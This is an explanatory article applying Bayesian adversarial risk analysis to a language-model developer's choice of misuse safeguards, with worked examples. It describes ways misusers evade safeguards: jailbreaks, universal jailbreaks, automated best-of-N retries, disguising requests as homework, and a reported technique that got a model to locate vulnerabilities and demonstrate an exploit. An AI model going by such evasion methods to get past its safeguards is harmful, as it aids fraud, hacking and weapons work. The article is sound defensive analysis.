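# Choosing safeguards against misusers of unknown type: adversarial risk analysis for deployed language models

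## The decision a developer faces

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a Bayesian method for choosing a defence against an intelligent opponent when the defender is unsure what the opponent wants, believes and can do. The defender expresses this uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Security analysts developed ARA for problems such as terrorism, piracy and computer intrusion. Companies that release large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now face a similar problem. A small share of users will try to get a model's help with fraud, hacking or weapons, and the developer has to decide in advance how to stop them.

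A misuser is a person or group trying to get a model to help with something harmful that its developer forbids. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, less likely to succeed or riskier for the misuser. Developers can adjust safeguards after release, but they have to choose the first set before anyone has attacked the finished product.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made such a decision in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the general public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic had in effect chosen two safeguard packages, where a package is a combination of safeguards that the developer treats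 as one option.

Anthropic had much less information about who would try to get past its safeguards. It expected motivated adversaries, including people who could make money from cyberattacks. In biology, it worried about state weapons programmes, and it warned in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A request to find a vulnerability in a piece of software might come from the engineer who maintains it, a hobbyist, a fraudster or a state hacking group, and all four might type the same words.

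Legitimate users also vastly outnumber misusers, so most of the requests a broad safeguard blocks are harmless. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If, hypothetically, safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, then out of a million sessions, 40,000 trigger safeguards and 100 belong to misusers. Even if the safeguards catch every misuser, they interrupt 399 legitimate sessions for each misuser session. The developer has to weigh many such false refusals (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks) against a few harms that may be very large.

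### The safeguards

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline forbidden requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation. An input classifier checks what the user sends, an output classifier checks what the model produces, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. When one fires, a less capable model usually answers instead and the user can see that this happened, which is less disruptive than an outright refusal.

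Identity checks tie an account to a real person. Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and a selfie, and does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. TechRadar quoted the company as saying it was introducing the check for "a few use cases". Account bans remove people the developer has caught breaking its rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. The total includes bans for breaches such as using the service from an unsupported region, so it is not a count of misusers in the sense used above.

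Patching means retraining the model or its classifiers on known attacks. Restricted release limits who can use the model, as with Mythos 5. The most restrictive option is to withhold a model. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

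These measures depend on one another, so it makes sense to compare packages rather than single safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses most of them together. It checks identities largely to make its bans more effective, since a banned user could otherwise open a new account a minute later. Its output classifiers supply examples for the patching it does every 24 hours.

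Misusers get past safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, for example by disguising the request or wrapping it in an odd format. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain, so whoever has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Testers in an outside bug bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and its stated aim is to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can step in before anyone uses them at scale. If so, a safeguard's value depends on which misusers are willing to spend the time and money to get past it.

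### Utility, type and best response

Reasoning about that willingness requires four terms from decision theory. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) give the example of an employee who wants a raise and first tries to understand what the boss values and how the boss will decide.

Suppose the employee can ask for $2,000 or $6,000. If the boss agrees, the employee gains that sum. If the boss refuses, relations sour, which the employee considers as bad as losing $1,000. These figures are the employee's utilities, numbers that represent how much someone wants each outcome. They are in dollars here only because money is easy to add up. The employee cannot be sure of the answer, so compares the two requests by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes.

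The probabilities depend on the boss's goals, budget and beliefs about how easily the employee could leave. The employee can't see these traits directly, and together they make up the boss's type. Suppose there are two types. A generous boss does better by granting either request than by refusing it, while a strict boss does better by granting $2,000 and refusing $6,000. Each of these reactions is a best response, which is the action that gives a person the highest expected utility, given their beliefs and what the other side has done.

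If the employee thinks there is a 40% chance that the boss is generous, asking for $6,000 has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = 1,800. Asking for $2,000 is better, because both types of boss grant it, for a certain utility of 2,000. At a 50% chance, the expected utility of asking for $6,000 rises to 2,500, so the employee should ask for the larger amount. The two requests are equally good when the chance is three in seven, about 43%. The best request changes with the employee's belief about the boss's type, even though the boss stays the same.

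A developer is in the employee's position, with the safeguard package in place of the request and the misuser in place of the boss. The misuser sees some of the package and reacts to it. The developer's problem is harder because there are many misusers of different types, and because the same package also affects everyone else who uses the model.

### Why an attack success rate is not enough

The figure that developers and researchers quote most often about safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that testers manage to get the model to answer. It seems natural to pick whichever of two safeguard packages has the lower rate.

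The attack success rate can be unreliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it depends on which requests the testers chose, what they allowed the attacker to do and who judged the answers. In one of their examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

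The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreaking method had scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first method got 392 tries at each request, while the second got one. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. In their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old and small model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times without a jailbreak, with the randomness of the model's output turned up, and got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge.

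Two systems with the same single-try rate can also behave differently under repeated attempts. Suppose one system answers any harmful request 2% of the time, at random, while another always answers 2% of harmful requests and never answers the rest. Both score 2% on a single try, but after 100 tries at each request, the first has answered about 87% of them and the second still only 2%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes how attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so a model that looks robust on one try may do badly.

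Better testing can fix some of this, because testers can report how the chance of success rises with the number of tries. But the point at which a real misuser stops depends on their type and on the rest of the package, so testers can't get it from that curve. At 1% per try, a hobbyist who gives up after five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time. A patient group with a script is almost certain to succeed, unless bans cut it off early and identity checks keep it from coming back.

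The rate also doesn't measure what a success is worth to the misuser. Three days after the June launch, the US government placed export controls on both Anthropic models, and the company suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, blocking the technique would mostly have sent misusers elsewhere. Displaced harm is the harm that misusers do with another model or tool after a safeguard turns them away. A developer that ignores it will overestimate how much harm its safeguards prevent.

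The company's position did not reassure everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter written while the models were still offline, noted that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so the danger would return if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5. Both sides accepted that jailbreaks of Fable 5 existed, but how much a jailbreak would unlock, and for whom, was in doubt, and a success rate does not measure either.

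Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that covers part of the gap. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to that flaw would have counted as severe then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The scale is an improvement on a bare percentage, but it still grades one technique at a time and does not forecast how many people would use the technique or what they would do once it stopped working.

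Safeguards also burden legitimate users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, it acknowledged, also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. In biology it had gone further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic defended the broad block by saying that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Whether or not that was the right decision, it required weighing the burden on legitimate users. An attack success rate doesn't measure that burden, so a developer that cared only about the rate could bring it to zero by releasing nothing.

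### What adversarial risk analysis offers

ARA lets the developer combine these missing pieces in one calculation. The developer describes the types of misuser it might face and how likely each is, then works through the decision from each type's point of view to estimate how likely misusers are to take each possible action under each package. It then picks the package with the highest expected utility, counting the burden on legitimate users as well as the harm. Classical game theory addresses similar problems but generally assumes common knowledge, meaning that all players know the same facts about the game, know that the others know them, and so on. Banks and colleagues consider that assumption frequently unrealistic, especially in fields where adversaries hide what they want and know. ARA supports only the defender's decision and allows for the defender's uncertainty about the adversaries.

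David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out adversarial risk analysis (ARA) in 2009, and it has since been used mainly in defence, counterterrorism and cybersecurity. Banks and colleagues list studies of a shipowner guarding against pirates, convoys crossing a road network where an enemy may lie in ambush, railway security, and cyber insurance. Researchers in machine learning have also used ARA to protect statistical classifiers from people who alter the data to fool them.

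Very little of ARA has been applied to language models. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published analysis that applies the full method to a developer's choice of safeguards, so anyone who does this is extending ARA rather than following an established practice. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) cites the 2009 paper but applies risk strategies that don't use probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a network of linked probabilities to estimate how much AI adds to the expected harm from cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues come closest, with a procedure that uses the effort testers need to evade safeguards to estimate the risk from novice misusers, which the developer then compares with a fixed threshold.

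## How the method turns beliefs about an attacker into a choice

The basic ARA model, called the sequential defend-attack model, has two players who move in turn. A defender picks a defence d, an attacker sees it and picks an action a, and an outcome s follows that depends partly on chance. For an AI developer, d is a safeguard package and s is the resulting harm. The misuser's action a might be to try jailbreaks for a week, switch to another model or give up. Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, prefer this model for cybersecurity, where defenders usually put their protections in place before anyone attacks.

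### If the defender knew the attacker

The defender starts with two inputs of its own. One is a utility function, u_D(d, a, s), which scores every combination of defence, action and outcome. The other is a set of probabilities, p_D(s|d, a), for how likely each outcome is once both sides have moved. Averaging over the outcomes gives the defender's expected utility for each pair of moves:

ψ_D(d, a) = Σ_s u_D(d, a, s) · p_D(s|d, a)

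The attacker also has a utility function u_A and probabilities p_A, and the same sum gives the attacker's expected utility, ψ_A(d, a). The attacker's probabilities may differ from the defender's. For example, a misuser may greatly overestimate a jailbreak's chance of success, and they will use their own estimate to decide whether to try it.

A defender who knew u_A and p_A could find the attacker's best response to each defence, then choose the defence whose best response does the least damage. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, do this for an organisation that can buy protection at any level from 0 to 9. Each level costs €50,000 more than the one below, and a successful attack costs the organisation €7 million. The attacker stands to gain about €2 million, loses about €0.5 million if the attack fails, and likes taking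 risks. At level 7 an attack works 10% of the time, which is enough for the attacker to try. At level 8 it works 5% of the time and the attacker stays away. The organisation should therefore buy level 8, because a lower level would invite an attack and level 9 would cost more with no added benefit.

This answer is sensitive to the attacker's taste for risk, which Ekin and colleagues describe with a coefficient set to 1. If the coefficient is 1.2, the same formulas make an attack at level 8 worthwhile, and the organisation should buy level 9. Nobody can measure a stranger's taste for risk precisely enough to tell these two values apart.

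### The attack forecast

ARA replaces the attacker's utility function and probabilities with random quantities, written U_A and P_A. They are random in the sense that the defender is unsure of them; the attacker may be perfectly clear about both. The defender describes this uncertainty with a probability distribution F, in which each possible pair of a utility function and a set of beliefs is one type of attacker. The attacker's expected utility then becomes random as well:

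Ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) · P_A(s|d, a)

Under a given defence, some types do best by attacking and others by staying away. The attack forecast, p_D(a|d), is the defender's probability that the attacker is of a type whose best response to d is a:

p_D(a|d) = Pr[a gives the highest Ψ_A(d, ·) of all the attacker's actions]

The defender then weights each possible action by its forecast and picks the d with the highest total:

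ψ_D(d) = Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) · p_D(a|d)

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, give a simple example in which the attacker can attack or stay out. For the attacker, a successful attack has utility 1, a failed attack has utility 0, and staying out has utility u, between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore attacks whenever their own estimate of the chance of success is above u.

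The defender doesn't know u but thinks low values are more likely than high ones, and so sets the probability that u is below any number x at 1 − (1 − x)². The defender also thinks the attacker's estimate of success is between 50% and 100% without the defence, and between 10% and 40% with it. Averaging the formula over those two ranges gives a 92% chance of an attack without the defence and a 43% chance with it.

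To complete the calculation with invented figures, suppose the defence costs 20, a successful attack costs 100, and the defender thinks attacks succeed 75% of the time without the defence and 25% with it. The expected loss is 0.92 × 0.75 × 100 = 69 without the defence and 20 + 0.43 × 0.25 × 100 ≈ 31 with it. A defender who forgot that the defence deters attackers, and used a 92% chance of attack in both cases, would calculate the loss with the defence as 43 instead of 31 and undervalue the defence.

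### The simulation, line by line

With more actions and more traits to consider, the probabilities soon become too awkward to work out by hand, so analysts estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and counting the results. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, sets out the procedure for the sequential game. For each defence d:

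1. Draw one attacker type from F, which fixes a utility function and a set of beliefs about outcomes.
2. Calculate that attacker's expected utility for every available action, given d.
3. Record the action with the highest expected utility.
4. Repeat the first three steps K times. The share of draws in which action a came out best is the estimate of p_D(a|d).
5. Average the defender's expected utility, ψ_D(d, a), over the K recorded actions.

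The defender then chooses the d with the best average. Using the same K types for every defence helps, because sampling error then affects all of them alike. With 1,000 draws, an estimated attack probability of 43% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with a million draws the error falls to 0.05 points.

The number of computations can grow very fast. El-Amine considers two sides that each divide their resources among several targets, in steps of a tenth. Two targets require about a million computations, three require 4 billion and five require 10 quadrillion. A developer comparing a handful of packages against a handful of misuser actions has a much smaller problem, and the main difficulty will be deciding what to put into F.

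### Chance, traits and ways of deciding

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is chance, such as whether a particular jailbreak attempt works, and p_D(s|d, a) represents it. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's traits, and the simulation represents it by drawing a type. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker gets from those traits to a decision. Step 3 of the simulation assumes that every attacker finds and takes the best available action, but real attackers may not.

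These are worth separating because evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others. For example, attack success rates are evidence only about the first. A developer might also know exactly what a group of fraudsters wants without knowing whether they compare their options or just repeat whatever worked last month.

A defender who is unsure how attackers decide can make a forecast under each of several assumptions and average the results. Banks and colleagues give the example of a defender who thinks an opponent is equally likely to be seeking an equilibrium, acting without strategy, or responding to a defender who acts without strategy. The average can also include models of imperfect choice, such as quantal response and prospect theory.

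### When the attacker cannot see the defence

In the sequential model the attacker sees the defence before acting and has no need to guess it. But developers keep some safeguards secret, and a misuser has to guess at those. Analysts treat this as a simultaneous game, in which neither side sees the other's move first. The attacker now needs a probability for each possible defence, and the defender, who doesn't know those probabilities either, has to treat them as one more random quantity, Π_A(d):

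Ψ_A(a) = Σ_d [Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) · P_A(s|d, a)] · Π_A(d)

To specify Π_A(d), the defender has to consider how the attacker would predict the defence. A careful attacker would base that prediction on what the defender wants and expects, including what the defender expects of the attacker, so this reasoning could go on forever.

Level-k reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson developed in the 1990s, breaks the regress into steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and a player at each higher level responds to an opponent one level below. A level-0 misuser might simply ask a model for malware. A level-1 developer blocks plain requests for malware. A level-2 misuser expects that and disguises the request as homework, so a level-3 developer trains its classifier on requests disguised this way.

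Banks and colleagues report that, outside highly structured games such as chess, people in experiments rarely go beyond level 2. For ARA, they advise the defender to stop at the level where it has no more information and to assign a non-informative distribution there, which favours no answer over another. The effort grows with each level. A level-1 analysis requires the attacker's utilities, beliefs about outcomes and guess about the defence. A level-2 analysis derives that guess from what the attacker thinks the defender wants, believes and expects.

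The defender can stop modelling the attacker's reasoning at a different point for each type of attacker. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009), a defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing an attacker clever enough to analyse the defender's own problem, and works through that attacker's reasoning. The defender has no idea how the other type would reason, so it directly assigns that attacker a guess about the defence. With 1,000 simulated draws, one defence had an expected utility of 77 and the other had 15, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

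Another option is to put a probability on each level and update it. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) models a convoy commander crossing a city while an insurgent leader sends reinforcements to one nearby junction each turn, which makes that junction 30% less valuable to the convoy. A level-0 insurgent reinforces the junction worth most to the convoy. A level-1 insurgent expects the convoy to avoid that junction and usually reinforces the second best. The commander starts by treating the two levels as equally likely and revises the odds after each junction. The commander learns slowly if the estimates of the junctions' values are poor, because a disappointing junction may have been reinforced or may never have been worth much.

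### How this differs from game theory

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. To find one in the sequential game, the defender has to know the attacker's utilities and probabilities. In the simultaneous game, each side has to know the other's, and game theorists usually assume that all of this is common knowledge.

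John Harsanyi relaxed that assumption in 1967 with games of incomplete information. Each player has a private type, and only the prior, a probability distribution over types that all players share, is common knowledge. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can against the strategies of the others. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, consider even the common prior unrealistic, and note that methods for doing without it have not been widely adopted. They also point out that a simultaneous Bayesian game with ten players requires 90 probability distributions, one for each player's view of each other player, while ARA requires only nine because it is used to advise a single player. This comparison somewhat understates the work ARA involves, since each of the nine may take several levels of reasoning to construct.

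In the sequential game, ARA and Harsanyi's approach recommend the same defence if they start from the same distribution over types. Banks and colleagues prove this by rearranging a sum. Harsanyi's defender takes each type τ in turn, finds its best response a_τ(d), and weights the result by the type's prior probability π(τ):

Σ_τ ψ_D(d, a_τ(d)) · π(τ)

Suppose there are three attacker types, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that under safeguard package d the first and third give up while the second persists. The terms for the first and third types both contain ψ_D(d, give up), so the sum is ψ_D(d, give up) × 0.7 + ψ_D(d, persist) × 0.3. This is the ARA formula, with 0.7 and 0.3 as the attack forecast. The attacker doesn't need to share the defender's prior, because the attacker can see d and responds to it.

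The rearrangement assumes that a given action does the same expected harm whichever type of attacker takes it. This is doubtful for language models, because an expert and a novice may both try jailbreaks and get very different results. A developer can instead make the outcome probabilities depend on the type as well as the action, and the two approaches will still agree.

In the simultaneous game, the answers can differ. Suppose a developer has enough staff to review flagged conversations about hacking or fraud, but not both, and keeps its choice secret. A misuser who could do either succeeds only on the topic that nobody reviews, and the developer loses 100 with each success. In the Nash equilibrium, each side chooses each topic with probability 1/2, and the developer's expected loss is 50.

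An ARA developer might reason that, after months of news about AI and hacking, the misuser probably expects the reviewers to be watching for hacking. Suppose the developer thinks the misuser puts the chance that they are at between 40% and 100%, with all values equally likely. The misuser will choose fraud whenever that figure is above 50%, which covers five-sixths of the range. The developer should therefore review fraud, and its expected loss falls to about 17. This could not happen in equilibrium, where the misuser's beliefs about the reviewers have to match what the developer does.

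The lower figure is only as reliable as the forecast. If the misuser guesses what the developer is doing and switches to hacking, the developer loses 100 every time, whereas choosing at random keeps the expected loss at 50 whatever the misuser does.

### The dispute of 1982

Statisticians and game theorists had already argued in the journal *Management Science* in 1982 over whether a player should rely on such a forecast. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated probabilities in games as a person's degrees of belief. According to Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, they held that players should use everything they know about how the others have behaved and are likely to behave, and that rational players who do so need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation*,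 from the same year, took a similar approach. Rios and colleagues describe it as asymmetric because it advises one party, given a probabilistic description of what the others will do.

Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help someone form sensible expectations about players even when they are not fully rational. Banks and colleagues list the game theorist Roger Myerson among the later critics. A follow-up, *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but held that their differences matter to managers making real decisions.

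Levi reports that Kadane and Larkey held that Bayesian rationality has no rule for how players should assign probabilities to each other's choices. On their view, a defender could therefore act rationally on any attack forecast, and this gap strengthened Harsanyi's objection.

ARA fills this gap by having the defender derive the forecast from the attacker's own decision problem. This uses the attacker's rationality, as Harsanyi wanted, without assuming that both sides know each other's utilities and beliefs. For example, if the defender is certain that one action is always worse for the attacker than another, ARA gives the worse action a probability of zero, much as a game theorist would rule it out. This seems a good answer to the objection about wasted information, but it moves the difficulty into F, the distribution over types, which still rests on the defender's judgement.

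It also remains unclear whether forecasts built this way are more accurate than an expert's direct guess. Ríos Insua and colleagues compared the two using variances that measure different things. Their figure for direct guesses, about 0.056, describes how widely the guesses would be spread if experts knew almost nothing. Their figure for ARA, 0.000022, describes how much the estimate varies across repeated simulations of 10,000 draws each. This is the ordinary sampling variance for that many draws when the true probability is two-thirds, as it is in their example. More draws would reduce it without adding any information about attackers. Ríos Insua and colleagues planned behavioural experiments to test properly whether ARA is more accurate.

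### A test on spam

Many published applications of ARA are worked illustrations. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses the sequential model to choose security controls and insurance for a firm with 60 people and 90 computers, whose competitor might try to take its website offline. The paper shows how to set up the calculation, but nobody can check whether the recommended controls were the best ones. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) reports a test that ARA could have failed, comparing an ARA spam filter with an ordinary one on email that a simulated spammer had altered.

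The test used 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and the data showed only which of 54 words each email contained. Both filters were trained on three-quarters of the emails and tested on the rest. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word separately. The simulated spammer could add one harmless-looking word to each spam message. The spammer gained 5 for each message that got through, lost 5 for each one the filter caught, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The spammer knew how likely the filter was to flag each version of a message, which made the test harder.

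The ARA filter asks what a message might have looked like before the spammer touched it. For a received message x′, it goes through every possible original x and classifies the message as spam if

Σ_x Pr(a spammer turns x into x′) · Pr(x|spam) > t

The threshold t is higher when the message looks more like legitimate mail and when false alarms do more harm. The first probability in the sum is a forecast of the attack, which the filter estimates by simulating many spammers with slightly different utilities and beliefs. To avoid an endless regress, Naveiro and colleagues let the spammer's belief about being caught vary around the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam.

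Over 100 random splits of the data, the ARA filter correctly classified 92% of the altered test emails and missed 18% of the spam, while the ordinary filter correctly classified 76% and missed half of the spam. The ARA filter also flagged fewer legitimate emails as spam, 1.9% compared with 6.8%. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.680, but only 0.068 is consistent with its reported accuracy.) The gap between the filters widened when the spammer could add two words. On two further collections of email, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while a faster, approximate version of the ARA filter missed 31% in one and 6% in the other.

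More surprisingly, the ARA filter did better on altered email than the ordinary filter did on unaltered email. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word takes so little effort that the spammer nearly always does it. The filter can therefore mostly ignore the possibility that a message is spam in its original form, so it lets through many legitimate emails that look like spam. But this advantage arises because the experimenters gave the spammer this habit and built the filter to expect it. If real spammers left some of their messages unaltered, the advantage would probably shrink.

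Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the filter is wrong about the spammer. They varied the spammer's belief about being caught and compared the ARA filter with a game-theoretic one that treated this belief as a known number. When the spammer behaved almost as assumed, the two filters did about equally well, and an ARA filter that allowed for too much uncertainty did slightly worse. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from the assumed value, the game-theoretic filter did worse, while the ARA filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. This is the best evidence in the study for modelling uncertainty about an attacker instead of guessing a single value. But the test varied only the spammer's beliefs and kept the spammer's goals and method of deciding as the filter assumed.

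The 2021 thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* extends this work to image processing. Language models are much harder to handle. The spammer in the main test had at most 55 options for each message, few enough for the experimenters to list. A misuser can rewrite a request in too many ways to list, spread it over several conversations or have another model rewrite it. Even in the small problem, the filter has to simulate up to 1,000 spammers for every possible original message, so an email containing ten of the 54 words requires about 11,000 simulated decisions. A developer is unlikely to run that many for each request to a chatbot, but it could when choosing a safeguard package, since it makes that choice only occasionally.

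The spam filter's decision also differed from a developer's. The filter judged messages one at a time after the spammer had acted, whereas a developer commits to a package of safeguards first and misusers then respond to it. The simulated spammer did not give up, move to another email provider or open a new account after a ban, and these reactions matter most when a developer compares packages. The way of building a forecast from uncertain goals and beliefs does carry over, and it still worked in the spam test when the attacker's beliefs differed from those assumed in the filter's design.

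## Setting out the options, the order of moves and what counts as a loss

The ARA formulas need a list of defence packages, an order of moves and a utility function, so a developer has to supply all three before it can run the simulation. If it leaves a package off the list, that package can't be chosen. If it leaves a type of loss out of the utility function, the results will favour packages that cause a lot of that loss. Banks and colleagues describe standard templates for the order of moves, but the developer has to draw up the list of packages and the utility function for its own case.

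### Which packages to compare

Five safeguards that a developer can switch on or off give 32 combinations, and some safeguards are also adjustable. The main setting on a classifier is its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all clearly malicious cybersecurity requests, such as writing ransomware, and all high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. The classifiers also block much of the low-risk work that both do, such as scanning public systems, which makes up most of the margin. They should allow ordinary debugging.

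A manageable list might contain six packages:

| Package | What the public gets | What vetted users get |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Refusal training, and bans for misusers the developer catches | The same |
| Narrow classifiers | The basic package plus classifiers with a small safety margin | The same |
| Broad classifiers | The basic package plus classifiers with a large margin; a weaker model answers blocked requests | The same |
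| Identity checks | Narrow classifiers, and a government ID for risky uses | The same |
| Split release | Broad classifiers | Fewer safeguards |
| Withholding | Nothing until the safeguards improve | Nothing, or early access |

Banks and colleagues report that, under fairly general conditions, ARA never recommends a package in the simultaneous game if another does better whatever misusers do, so the worse package can be crossed off the list. In the sequential game, crossing it off can be a mistake, because the package affects what misusers do. Suppose a developer loses 100 if a misuser attacks and nothing otherwise. An identity check that adds 10 to the loss in both cases and stops no attack under way looks worse than no check, with losses of 110 and 10. But if the check deters misusers and cuts the chance of an attack from 90% to 40%, the expected loss falls from 90 to 50.

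A split release is useful where the same request can be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. Anthropic blocks exploit development on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through two verification programmes for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

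The developer also has to be able to carry out every package on the list. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so releasing only to US nationals was not an option.

The list of options should include withholding the model, even if the developer expects to reject it. Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had chosen this option for its new frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe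 more capable models require". The company therefore paused general release until it could improve the classifiers, which delayed some launches.

The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, and some news reports, including Johnson's, conflated the two. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes them. Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment. This decision is separate from deciding how to stop customers misusing a finished model.

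A release pause is a plan to release later with better classifiers, so the developer has to estimate how much the classifiers will improve and how long that will take. A pause doesn't eliminate harm from misuse, because misusers can keep using models that are already on sale. The commercial cost is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he was talking about the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), but this is poor evidence of what a pause costs, because Amodei announced several things at once and the figure reflects only one morning's share price.

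### Who moves when, and what they can see

The defend-attack template, in which the attacker sees the defence and then acts, fits the safeguards that misusers can see. Misusers know whether a developer asks for ID. They can also read Anthropic's detailed list of what its classifiers should block, and Anthropic tells users when a classifier has blocked a request.

A developer might use this template even for safeguards that misusers see only in part. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, recommend a similar assumption for auditing the human feedback that developers use in training. They consider it conservative because an audit policy that works when some of it leaks should also work when less does. The same reasoning applies to safeguards that misusers could evade if they knew about them.

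It fails for safeguards that work by deterrence. In the earlier example of a defence that costs 20, the expected loss was about 31 because attackers could see the defence and many stayed away. If they didn't know it was there, they would attack as often as before and the expected loss would be 43. A developer that wrongly assumed attackers could see the defence would therefore underestimate the loss.

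Defend-attack with private information is the template for hidden details. The attacker sees the defence d but not some further fact V, which the defender knows and which affects the outcome. For a language model, V might be the score at which a classifier blocks a request, or the patterns of use that prompt staff to review an account. The attacker has to average over the possible values of V, and may take d as a clue to them:

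Ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_v [Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) · P_A(s|d, a, v)] · P_A(v|d)

Suppose a misuser has a jailbreak that works 90% of the time against a lax threshold and 10% of the time against a strict one. Success is worth 10 to the misuser, and failure is worth −4 because it may lead to a ban. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4/14, or 29%, so the misuser will try unless they think the threshold is at least 77% likely to be strict. A developer with no idea what the misuser believes might treat every belief from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and would then forecast a 77% chance of an attack.

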